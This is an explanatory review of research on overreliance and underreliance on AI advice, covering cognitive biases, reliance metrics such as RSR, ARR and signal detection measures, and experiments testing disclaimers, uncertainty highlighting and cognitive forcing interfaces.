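# Side Effects of Interfaces Designed to Reduce Overreliance on AI

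## Overreliance, underreliance and the interface changes meant to correct them

People now make many decisions with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, or a programmer reads a suggested function, and then decides whether to accept it. Overreliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting AI advice that is right and would have improved the decision. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

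Parasuraman and Riley described overreliance and underreliance on automation in 1997, calling them "misuse" and "disuse" (cited in Ibrahim, Collins et al., *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, 2025). To reduce overreliance, designers often add a delay, a question, a warning or some other obstacle between the user and the advice. These interface changes can have side effects. Users may reject good advice, stick to their own first answer, lose patience or stop using the tool.

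### Four outcomes of one piece of advice

A physician reads a short case and decides which of two forms of rosacea, a skin disease that reddens the face, the patient has. An AI system then shows her its answer, with sources, and she may keep her choice or change it.

A user relies correctly on an AI system when she accepts its right answer, and correctly on herself when she keeps her own correct answer over the system's wrong one. Rejecting a right answer from the system is underreliance, and accepting a wrong one is overreliance. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, sets out these four outcomes as a grid.

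The rosacea question comes from an experiment by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then with CORA, a system built on the language model Llama-4 Scout that looks up guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them. That gave 736 decisions. In 219 of them exactly one party, the physician or CORA, was right at the start, so the physician's response to the advice could decide the result:

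| | Advice accepted | Advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician's first answer wrong (171 decisions) | 110 | 61 (underreliance) |
| CORA wrong, physician's first answer right (48 decisions) | 17 (overreliance) | 31 |

(The physicians overturned 23 right answers in all. The other six reversals came, by subtraction, on questions where CORA also had the right answer.)

Average accuracy rose substantially, from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the average does not show how often the physicians relied on CORA too little or too much. They erred a little over a third of the time in both rows. Because CORA was right far more often than wrong, they lost 61 correct answers to underreliance and 17 to overreliance. A designer who read only the second row would try to make these physicians more suspicious of CORA, even though underreliance was the more common error.

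### The biases behind the errors

Overreliance and underreliance are behaviours. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that this separates overreliance from trust, an attitude that may or may not lead to it. One possible cause of overreliance is a cognitive bias, a systematic error that arises when someone uses a mental shortcut. Four such biases recur in this literature.

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier developed the idea in aviation research for NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report on part of that work, distinguishes omission errors, where people miss a problem because the aid failed to flag it, from commission errors, where people follow the aid without checking or against what their other instruments show. In one of her experiments, 80 students flew simulated flights, tracking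 a target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the monitor's recommendation contradicted the gauges or map. Students followed it an average of 3.92 times out of six, although Skitka's team had told them that the other instruments were always accurate and the monitor was not.

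The students with the monitor still did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. Despite the automation bias in this experiment, removing the monitor would have lowered their overall accuracy.

Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside simulated suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers. Because the sequence of ten correct suggestions followed by a 30% error rate was artificial, these figures show how far a wrong suggestion can mislead a specialist but give little indication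 of how often that happens in a clinic.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of overreliance, is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than the alternative. For example, a manager might see a sales forecast miss badly once and go back to her own less accurate guesses. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term in 2015, and in 2018 they found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can alter its forecasts. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, replotted their data and found that the alterations did not improve accuracy. Among people who chose the algorithm, those who could make only small adjustments were about as accurate as the unaltered model, and those who could change ten forecasts outright were less accurate.

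Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees or thinks of. In a 1974 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The average guess was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. People given AI advice can anchor on the AI's suggestion, which leads to overreliance, or on their own first answer, which leads to underreliance. The interface's designers decide whether users see the suggestion before they form their own answer.

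Egocentric discounting means giving one's own opinion more weight than an adviser's when their accuracy does not justify it. The evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, a format Sniezek and Buckley described in 1995. A person makes an estimate, hears someone else's and then revises their own. Suppose a pathologist thinks that 40% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells and an equally good adviser says 60%. Weighting the two estimates equally gives 50%. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites research finding that people typically move only about 30% of the way towards the adviser's estimate, which here means 46%.

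Their own experiment shows how hard it is to tell when one of these labels applies. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate tumour cell percentages on 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI prediction shown. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate, which Rosbach and colleagues call anchoring. But under the split-the-difference rule, the experts should have weighted the two roughly equally, and the AI improved their performance overall. The study's better evidence of bias is that experts dropped a correct first assessment for an inaccurate AI one in about 7% of cases.

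Collins sees no reason to call it a bias when people follow an AI based on the best information they have. He discusses experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues (2022) told participants that a model predicting students' exam results was 85% accurate, and picked practice examples that bore this out. On the main task of the second experiment, the model was around 60% accurate. Passi and colleagues quote a clearer version of the same point from Fok and Weld, who consider a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should take the AI's answer, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A single case of overreliance therefore does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. To show a bias, researchers have to compare what the person did with what they should have done given what they knew.

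Frustration is an emotion rather than a bias, and it doesn't consistently push users toward one kind of error. An annoyed user may accept a suggestion just to get the box off the screen, dismiss every suggestion, or close the program. Frustration is relevant here because the obstacles meant to reduce overreliance can cause it, and because it changes users' decisions without changing their beliefs about the AI's accuracy. The same is true of reactance, which is resistance to a measure because it feels like a restriction on one's freedom.

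### Where automation bias stands in 2026

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats automation bias as an established risk that has carried over from older automation to current AI. It reports that evidence of the bias in work with generative AI grew over the preceding year, and that the bias varies in size and persistence with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

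In one study, 2,784 participants did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. Overreliance therefore rose when advice took more effort to reject. The obstacles that designers add mostly make advice harder to accept instead, which should lower acceptance, but nothing in the mechanism suggests that it would lower acceptance of wrong advice only.

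Bengio and colleagues write that making people think slowly and deliberately can counteract shortcuts such as anchoring on the first suggestion, but that the usefulness of the proposed measures depends heavily on context. They add that people often hand work to an AI because it is convenient, so an intervention that forces them to do without it works against their incentives and gives up some of the benefit of using it.

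### Five kinds of intervention

Most of the interface changes add friction, a deliberate increase in the time, effort or thought needed to obtain or accept AI output. They fall into five types, though real products combine them.

Some interfaces require the user to answer a question about the case, give a reason or consider an alternative before continuing. Others show the AI's answer only after the user has made a decision, as Chanda and colleagues did with physicians. A simpler approach is to add delays and extra clicks, which slow the user down without asking her to think about anything in particular.

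The fourth family adds information, such as an explanation, a confidence score, a warning or a second opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 physicians, the interface showed a numeric accuracy rating and a traffic light next to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. However, Passi and colleagues warn that every kind of explanation can backfire and increase overreliance. The last family is selective use, where the interface intervenes only in some cases. For example, it might show alternative answers when the AI's confidence is low and only the top answer when confidence is high.

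A cognitive forcing function is a friction that makes the user reason about the task before going on. The idea came from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), the physician Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors could learn to catch them by monitoring their own reasoning. He described strategies at universal, generic and specific levels. *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) ranked these strategies by how strongly they force a change in behavior. The strongest make an error impossible, such as removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards. Explicit if-then rules are weaker, and encouragement is weaker still. The paper describes a *cognitive* forcing function as a rule that clinicians consciously apply to make themselves consider alternatives.

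Doctors had to apply Croskerry's rule themselves, but when interface designers adopted it, they had the software impose it. Doctors also used the rule to question their own first impressions, whereas users of an AI tool are usually meant to question the machine's suggestion, even though the machine may well be a better judge than they are. The medical evidence was also less settled than the designers' adoption of the rule might suggest. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports that mental health professionals trained in cognitive errors and debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases, but that training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases.

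### Less acceptance or better judgment

When a designer adds an obstacle and users accept less wrong advice, they may have become better at telling wrong advice from right, or just more reluctant to accept any advice. In the second case, they also reject more good advice, but researchers who measure only overreliance will still count the obstacle as a success.

The dermatology counts show what the difference is worth. With CORA the physicians ended on 608 right answers out of 736. Imagine an obstacle that makes them drop one acceptance in five, whatever the quality of the advice. They would avoid three or four of their 17 wrong acceptances and lose 22 of their 110 corrections. Overreliance would fall by a fifth, and accuracy would slip from 82.6% to about 80%. Now imagine a change that lets them see through half of the wrong advice they had accepted and leaves the 110 corrections alone. Accuracy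 would rise to nearly 84%. (The sum comes out differently for a poor system. If the AI is usually wrong when it disagrees with the user, blanket reluctance pays.)

Some evidence suggests that the first pattern is common enough to worry about. Rastogi and colleagues' second experiment varied how much time people had and what they knew of the model's confidence. Collins noticed from the charts that wherever participants followed less of the wrong advice, they also followed less of the right advice, so overall performance hardly differed between conditions. He was judging by eye from a published figure, so this is suggestive at most.

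The physicians in the CORA study showed a similar pattern, though nobody had assigned them to different interfaces. They underrelied most in the cases where they hardly overrelied at all. When they thought none of the cited sources supported CORA's answer, they kept a correct first answer in 23 of 25 cases where CORA was wrong, but took its advice in only 17 of 50 cases where it was right and they were wrong. When they thought at least one source supported the answer, they accepted 93 of 121 right answers but rejected only 8 of 23 wrong ones. Source support was still a useful cue, since CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer.

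An obstacle in an interface can change two things, which signal detection theory (the psychology of how people tell signal from noise) calls discrimination and the acceptance threshold. Discrimination is how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice. The acceptance threshold is how readily the person accepts advice of any quality. A change in the threshold alone can reduce overreliance, but a designer who wants better decisions needs to improve discrimination.

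## How to tell better judgment from general distrust

Researchers need to measure how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Both rates are needed to tell whether an interface has helped people distinguish right advice from wrong or only made them less willing to accept any advice. Researchers combine the rates in several ways, and some combinations can make general distrust look like good judgment.

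### Rates of accepting and rejecting advice

Most experiments measure these rates as the dermatology experiment did, by recording one answer before the advice and another after it. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) excludes the cases where the first answer matched the advice and sorts the rest into four outcomes.

Sometimes the advice would improve the participant's answer. If she follows it, that is positive LLM reliance (PL), and if she doesn't, negative self-reliance (NS). (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) At other times the advice would not improve her answer. Keeping her own is then positive self-reliance (PS), and switching is negative LLM reliance (NL). Two rates follow:

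RLR = PL / (PL + NS)

RSR = PS / (PS + NL)

Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of correct advice that people accept, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of wrong advice that they reject. A low RLR means underreliance and a low RSR means overreliance. The physicians who used CORA had an RLR of 0.64 (110 of 171) and an RSR of 0.65 (31 of 48).

Many papers call the first rate relative AI reliance, or RAIR. Schemmer and colleagues defined RAIR and RSR in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. In those formulas, RSR counts only cases where the person's first answer was right. Bo and colleagues also count cases where the participant and the AI gave different wrong answers. They treat keeping the first answer as the better choice there, because switching gains nothing and the participant may learn from working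 on the problem herself. Two studies that both report an RSR of 0.6 may therefore have measured different things.

Bo and colleagues also combine the two rates into an appropriate reliance ratio (ARR):

ARR = RLR / (1 − RSR)

The ARR is the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the acceptance rate for wrong advice. At an ARR of 1, people accept advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. The physicians' ARR was 0.64 / 0.35, or about 1.8.

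When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the adviser's figure. This is the weight of advice (WoA):

WoA = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses that a jar holds 300 chickpeas, sees advice of 500 and settles on 400 has a WoA of 0.5. WoA is 0 if she keeps her guess and 1 if she adopts the advice. The 30% shift typical of egocentric discounting is a WoA of 0.3. The formula gives extreme values when the advice is close to the first guess. For example, going from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544 gives −69.3. Bo and colleagues dropped values above 5 or below −5. WoA also doesn't measure whether the shift was a good idea. To get RLR and RSR from it, researchers have to know which advice was worth following and choose a cutoff for what counts as following it.

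### Discrimination and the acceptance threshold as numbers

Signal detection theory dates from the 1940s. In its original form, someone takes a noisy measurement and decides that a signal is present if the measurement is above a threshold (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020, *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*).

The theory carries over to advice if each piece of advice gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Right advice gives a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, because a fluent wrong answer can be more convincing than a clumsy right one. The user accepts whatever seems sound enough. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression from right advice and the average from wrong advice, in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, c, is the point above which she accepts, measured from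 the midpoint between the two averages. Both come from the acceptance rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right advice that people accept (RLR), and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept (1 − RSR). The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

Suppose a group accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, which gives a d′ of 1 and a c of −0.5. After a designer adds a warning, the group accepts 50% of right advice and 16% of wrong advice. Overreliance has fallen by about two-thirds, but d′ is still 1, so the group is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Only c has changed, from −0.5 to +0.5.

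A negative c means that people lean towards accepting advice, and a positive c means that they lean towards rejecting it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied these measures to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions about skin lesions, deepfake videos, hotel reviews and other material. When the AI disagreed with people's first judgment, they rejected 80% of its wrong advice but accepted only 34% of its right advice. Those two averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so the low overreliance came largely from a general reluctance to change their minds.

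Both d′ and c depend on what a paper counts as a hit, so values from different papers may not be comparable. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. A hit meant detecting a theme that was present, whatever the AI had recommended. Some participants saw recommendations that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4 and set to be 70% accurate. These participants needed less evidence to say yes than people working without AI, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34 depending on the design. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between designs, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed the change.

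Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) use the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* for a job test in which candidates correct an AI's draft. Their hit is an error corrected, so a positive c means that the candidate tends to leave the AI's text alone, whereas for Berger and colleagues it means the opposite. They point out that if a test scores only the errors caught, candidates can do well by being suspicious of everything, so they place true but surprising statements next to the errors. They also deal with the case where someone accepts every piece of right advice, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual correction adds half to the count and one to the total, so accepting five out of five becomes 5.5 / 6, or 0.92.

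### Three interventions tested with GPT-4o

Bo and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid study participants, and kept 397 after attention checks. Each participant answered two difficult logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many beans were in two photographed jars, one with 403 chickpeas and one with 856 jellybeans. They answered alone, then saw advice labelled as ChatGPT's and answered again, with a small bonus for right answers at both stages. The researchers had prepared the advice in advance with GPT-4o and deliberately included both good and bad advice, so the results show how people respond to advice, not how accurate GPT-4o was.

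A control group saw a recommended answer with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a disclaimer underneath, reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. For a third group, the researchers highlighted in red or pink the words that GPT-4o had generated with low probability, to signal uncertainty. The fourth group got an implicit answer. On the LSAT, this was an argument for one option without naming it, and for the jars it was a calculation without its last step.

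Advice raised accuracy on the LSAT questions from 36.0% to 46.1%. Participants would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the correct answer whenever either they or the AI had it. In the jar task, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it, and always choosing the closer of the two estimates would have cut it to 29.0%. Better judgment about when to follow the advice could therefore have improved performance substantially on both tasks, but none of the interventions significantly changed final performance on either.

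The LSAT reliance figures are more informative. In the table, RLR, RSR and ARR come from the paper. The d′ and c values are calculated from those pooled rates, and Bo and colleagues did not compute or test them.

| | RLR | RSR | ARR | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.66 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.62 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 0.52 | 0.62 | 1.35 | 0.36 | +0.13 |
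| Implicit answer | 0.58 | 0.63 | 1.54 | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Judged only on overreliance, the disclaimer was the least effective of the three interventions. The highlighting and the implicit answer raised RSR the most, both by statistically significant amounts (p = .01 and p = .002). But both groups also accepted correct advice less often than the control group, although neither drop was significant by itself. The calculated values suggest that highlighting mostly made participants more distrustful, since c rose by 0.41 and d′ by only 0.10. The implicit answer seems to have both increased distrust and improved judgment.

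The disclaimer group rejected more wrong advice than the control group and accepted slightly more right advice. Its threshold hardly changed, and its d′ was more than twice the control group's. It was also the only group with a significantly higher ARR than the control group (p = .04).

That result could easily be due to chance. Each RLR in the table is based on only 50 or 60 decisions, so the standard error is very roughly 0.2 for each d′ and 0.1 for each c. The disclaimer's advantage in d′ is then about one and a half standard errors. The threshold shifts in the other two groups are better supported, at more than two standard errors each. The paper also makes twelve comparisons of ARR with the control group, and the disclaimer's is the only one with p below .05. Even if no intervention had any effect, twelve independent tests would produce at least one such result almost half the time.

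The jar estimates are inconclusive. Bo and colleagues analysed them with three cutoffs, counting advice as accepted if a participant moved towards it at all, moved more than halfway, or adopted it almost completely. The disclaimer group's ARR was higher than the control group's at every cutoff, but the difference was never significant. Highlighting made people hesitate to adopt advice completely, whether or not it was good. At the strictest cutoff, RLR was 0.47 in the control group and 0.30 with highlighting (p = .02).

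Even if the disclaimer works, its effect may not last. Participants saw it four times in a session that typically lasted about ten minutes, but someone who uses a chatbot every day would see it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning, as hospital staff stop noticing alarms that are usually false.

### Confidence, time and ratings

After each answer, participants rated their confidence from 1 to 5. On the LSAT questions, confidence across all four groups rose more after people wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they made the right decision about it (p = .02). Ideally, it would rise less. Highlighting was the only condition in which this pattern was significant by itself (p = .03), which is a concern because highlighting was meant to communicate uncertainty.

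The disclaimer did better here too, at least among participants who took the advice. Their confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right (p = .04). In the jar task, only the implicit answer group's confidence changes tracked the quality of their decisions. Bo and colleagues suggest that some of these participants knew the advice could help them but didn't want to do the arithmetic.

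The researchers also divided the time people spent on the advice by the time they had spent on the question alone. This ratio was close to the control group's for the disclaimer, significantly higher for highlighting and highest for the implicit answer, where it nearly doubled on the jars. The disclaimer had the best reliance results even though it was the quickest of the three interventions, so a designer can't take a longer reading time as proof that users are thinking harder about whether the advice is right.

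At the end, participants rated from 1 to 7 how accurate and helpful the advice seemed and how confident it had made them. All three interventions made the advice seem less helpful. Highlighting also lowered the other two ratings, even though the quality of the underlying advice was the same. However, the ratings were a poor guide to behaviour. People who often used chatbots rated the advice higher but were no more likely to follow it.

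### How distrust can raise the ratio

ARR is convenient because it reduces two rates to one number, but it can rise when people simply become more suspicious. The LSAT control group, with a d′ of 0.26, accepted 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, for an ARR of about 1.2. If these people grew so wary that they accepted only 20% of right advice, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong (the same d′), they would accept 13.5% of wrong advice. Their ARR would rise to about 1.5, nearly the implicit answer's score, even though they would now reject 80% of right advice. The ratio rises because the two acceptance rates shrink proportionally more than the gap between them.

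Something similar seems to have happened with the jars. At the most sensitive cutoff, the implicit answer reduced RLR from 0.91 to 0.67 and raised RSR from 0.15 to 0.43. ARR went up, from 1.07 to 1.18, though not significantly. The same calculation as before gives a d′ of 0.30 for the control group and 0.26 for the implicit answer group, while c goes from −1.19 to −0.31. People had become much less willing to use the advice and no better at judging it. At the halfway cutoff, the implicit answer group followed good and bad advice equally often, 45% of the time. (Some of them may have tried to follow it and got the last step of the calculation wrong.)

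Comparisons across studies can mislead in the same way. Berger and colleagues' average acceptance rates across ten datasets give an ARR of 1.7. That is higher than any group's ARR on the LSAT questions, although people in the ten datasets rejected two-thirds of the correct advice.

RSR is even easier to misread on its own, because people who reject nearly all advice also score high. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) reports an average RSR of 0.85 in a dermatology task, but the average RAIR was 0.10, so participants almost never took the AI's advice even when it would have corrected them. In an art task from the same paper, people who were more accurate when the AI misled them tended to be less accurate when it was right (a rank correlation of −0.42). This would be expected if people differed mainly in how sceptical they were of the AI, rather than in how well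 they could tell good advice from bad.

Researchers can also test for a change in discrimination without computing d′. They fit a statistical model of whether people follow the advice, and check whether the intervention has a different effect when the AI is right than when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this for explanations. They improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on following the AI did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. (A non-significant difference doesn't prove that there was none, of course, and detecting one takes a large sample.)

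In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu and colleagues compare people's results with those of an ideal decision-maker on the same task. Part of the shortfall comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the rest comes from failing to distinguish the cases where following it would improve the result. This is close to the split between c and d′, but it measures both problems by how much they worsen results.

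### How much distrust is right

Higher discrimination is always better, other things being equal. There is no such rule for the threshold, because the best value depends on how good the AI is compared with the user. Berger and colleagues show why with a simple model of yes-or-no decisions. If p is the person's accuracy alone and q is the AI's, then the accuracy of the person with advice is:

pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

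The first term covers cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start. The second covers cases where the person is right, the AI is wrong and the person rejects its advice. The third covers cases where the person is wrong and accepts the AI's correction. The model assumes that the person and the AI err independently and that people never abandon an answer the AI agrees with.

In the hotel review data, people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87%. In the model, these accuracies make accepting one more percentage point of right advice worth over six times as much as rejecting one more point of wrong advice. These people would have done better just by trusting the AI more. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and rejecting wrong advice was worth slightly more than accepting right advice. Shifting the threshold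 would not have helped much there, and only better discrimination between right and wrong advice could have made a large difference.

The dermatology experiment is more like the hotel reviews. The physicians' rates give a d′ of 0.74 and a c of almost exactly 0, so they had no general leaning for or against CORA's advice. But CORA was right in 171 of the 219 cases where only the physician or only CORA was right. Meyer and Kuchar's formula for the best threshold sets c times d′ equal to the natural logarithm of the odds that the advice is wrong, if all errors are equally bad. For odds of 48 to 171, c is about −1.7, which means accepting nearly everything. Accepting all of CORA's answers would have given the physicians 644 right answers out of 736 instead of 608. Some medical errors do more harm than others, so this isn't a recommendation for a clinic, but it shows how many right answers a neutral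 threshold can lose when the adviser is usually right.

People seldom get this adjustment right by themselves. Meyer and Kuchar review decades of experiments in which people moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern known as "sluggish beta". They also calculate how well a person and a yes-or-no aid can do together when both are detecting the same event. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3, but if the aid has a d′ of 2, the pair can reach only 2.06. In the second case the person can add almost nothing, and trusting the aid too little will make the pair worse than the aid alone.

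### When the user and the AI already agree

RLR and RSR leave out every case where the person's first answer matched the AI's advice because, as He, Kuiper and Gadiraju explain in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), the final answer in those cases gives no clear sign of whether the person relied on the system. The person might have given the same answer without the AI.

The exclusion can remove a lot of data when the AI is accurate, because an accurate AI agrees with competent users most of the time. In the dermatology experiment, only 219 of the 736 decisions count toward the two rates. Bo and colleagues lost less, about 13% of their LSAT answers and 11% of their estimates, partly because they had included so much bad advice.

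*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lays out the eight possible combinations of a right or wrong first answer, right or wrong advice, and a right or wrong final answer. RAIR and RSR cover only four of these, and some of the missing ones matter for side effects. In one, a user has the right answer, sees the AI confirm it and then changes it anyway. The physicians did this six times, and a warning or a demand to reconsider could easily cause it. In another, a user makes the same mistake as the AI and keeps it. An obstacle that made the user think again might correct the mistake, but neither rate would show the benefit.

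The exclusion also affects what d′ means. With Schemmer's definitions, H comes only from cases where the person was wrong at first, and F only from cases where she was right. People often have some sense of how sure they are. A physician may reject a wrong suggestion because she is certain of her own diagnosis, without noticing anything wrong with the suggestion. A higher d′ can therefore mean that people have become better at judging either the advice or their own answers.

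Lu, Wang and Yin decided against using RSR and RAIR in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a set of experiments on giving people a second opinion alongside the AI's. One main reason was that in the work they wanted to imitate, such as labelling data with AI help, people see the recommendation immediately and never record the first answer needed to calculate these rates. The other was that they thought cases where a person's first answer matched the AI's were informative, since someone who then abandons that answer must distrust the AI a great deal. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that matched the person's final answer, and underreliance as the share of right recommendations that did not match it.

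These measures use every decision and don't require users to answer before seeing the advice, but they count coincidental agreement with the AI as reliance. Someone who never looks at the advice and gets 88% of yes-or-no questions right will appear to accept 88% of the AI's right advice and reject 88% of its wrong advice. Her d′ will be about 2.3, even though she can't tell good advice from bad without reading it. An obstacle that led skilled users to ignore the AI could raise their d′ towards that figure, again making general distrust look like better judgment.

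## Making people reason before they accept advice

A cognitive forcing function is more likely than most kinds of friction to improve discrimination between right and wrong advice. A delay or an extra click makes all advice harder to accept, whereas reasoning about the task should lead users to reject wrong advice more often than right advice, because they are more likely to find problems with it. This only works if users actually do the reasoning and know enough for it to help.

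### How forcing should work and where it can fail

These designs are based on the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic (System 1) and the other slow and effortful (System 2). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) argue in *To Trust or to Think* that people rarely use System 2 on AI advice because checking every suggestion takes effort. Instead, they form a general impression of how competent the AI is and use it to decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation may not change this, since people can take its presence as a sign of competence without examining what it says.

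Suppose someone wants to cut the carbohydrates in her dinner, and an app tells her which ingredient to replace. The app has been right all week, so she follows it without looking at her plate. A forcing function might interrupt her by first asking which ingredient she would replace, so that she has to look. She picks the rice. The app then recommends replacing the chicken, and the disagreement gives her a reason to read the explanation. She notices that the app's list of ingredients leaves out the rice, and she rejects the advice. If the app had also said rice, she could have accepted its answer with little extra effort.

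Each step in getting people to reason before they accept advice can fail. A user asked to name an ingredient, for example, may pick one at random to get past the question. Fischer and Schraffenberger, in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?*, point out that researchers have no simple way to measure how much people engage with a decision. Researchers mostly have to infer it from the answers people give.

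People may also think hard and still not know enough to judge the advice. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025) describes two studies with different tasks, in which people often relied on the AI appropriately when decisions were easy but overrelied much more when decisions were hard. Someone who has no idea of the answer has little choice but to follow the recommendation, even after being made to think for longer.

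Or her own answer may be wrong. If she has picked the chicken and the app correctly suggests rice, the disagreement might make her check, but it might also make her defend her choice, in which case the forcing function has led to underreliance.

Some researchers doubt that habit is the main problem. In *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. In five studies with 731 participants, overreliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much money was at stake. The researchers suggest that explanations in some earlier experiments failed to reduce overreliance because they didn't make checking easy enough.

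Interrupting overreliance may be enough to stop it if it is a habit. But if people are choosing to save effort, they will make the same choice after the interruption unless checking has become easier or mistakes have worse consequences. A forcing function could still help by getting them to do part of the checking, so that judging the advice properly takes less additional effort.

### Three forcing designs and a simulated AI

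Buçinca and colleagues tested forcing functions with a task much like the dinner example. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. People chose each ingredient from a list of about ten.

The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. It recognised the main source of carbohydrates in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing the one with the next most carbohydrates, which was low in them. Participants used two interfaces and answered 12 scored questions with each, three of which came with wrong advice.

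Two of the interfaces showed the suggestion immediately, with a simple explanation. It listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity of four possible substitutes. One of the two also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three interfaces with AI were forcing designs:

- People had to click a button to see the suggestion. (Advice that nobody asked for can provoke reactance.)
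- People answered alone, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message told them that the AI was processing the image.

People answered another group of questions without AI help. The table shows the average share of questions on which people identified the main source of carbohydrates, and how often they followed wrong advice. The last row is calculated from the other averages.

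| | No AI | Simple explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions: correct | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Wrong advice: correct | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Wrong advice: followed it | – | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Right advice: correct (calculated) | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

(The "no AI" figures are for the same questions, answered without seeing the advice.)

When the advice was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, from 0.08 to 0.27, and reduced overreliance from 0.64 to 0.48 (p = .003). The share of other mistakes barely changed, from 0.27 to 0.26, so correct answers replaced nearly all of the lost overreliance. This is consistent with people looking at the plate and working out what was on it.

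However, people with no AI got 49% of these questions right, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The improvement was also smaller on the whole decision, which also required choosing the best substitute. When the advice was wrong, correct decisions rose from 3% to 9%. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but that change was not significant.

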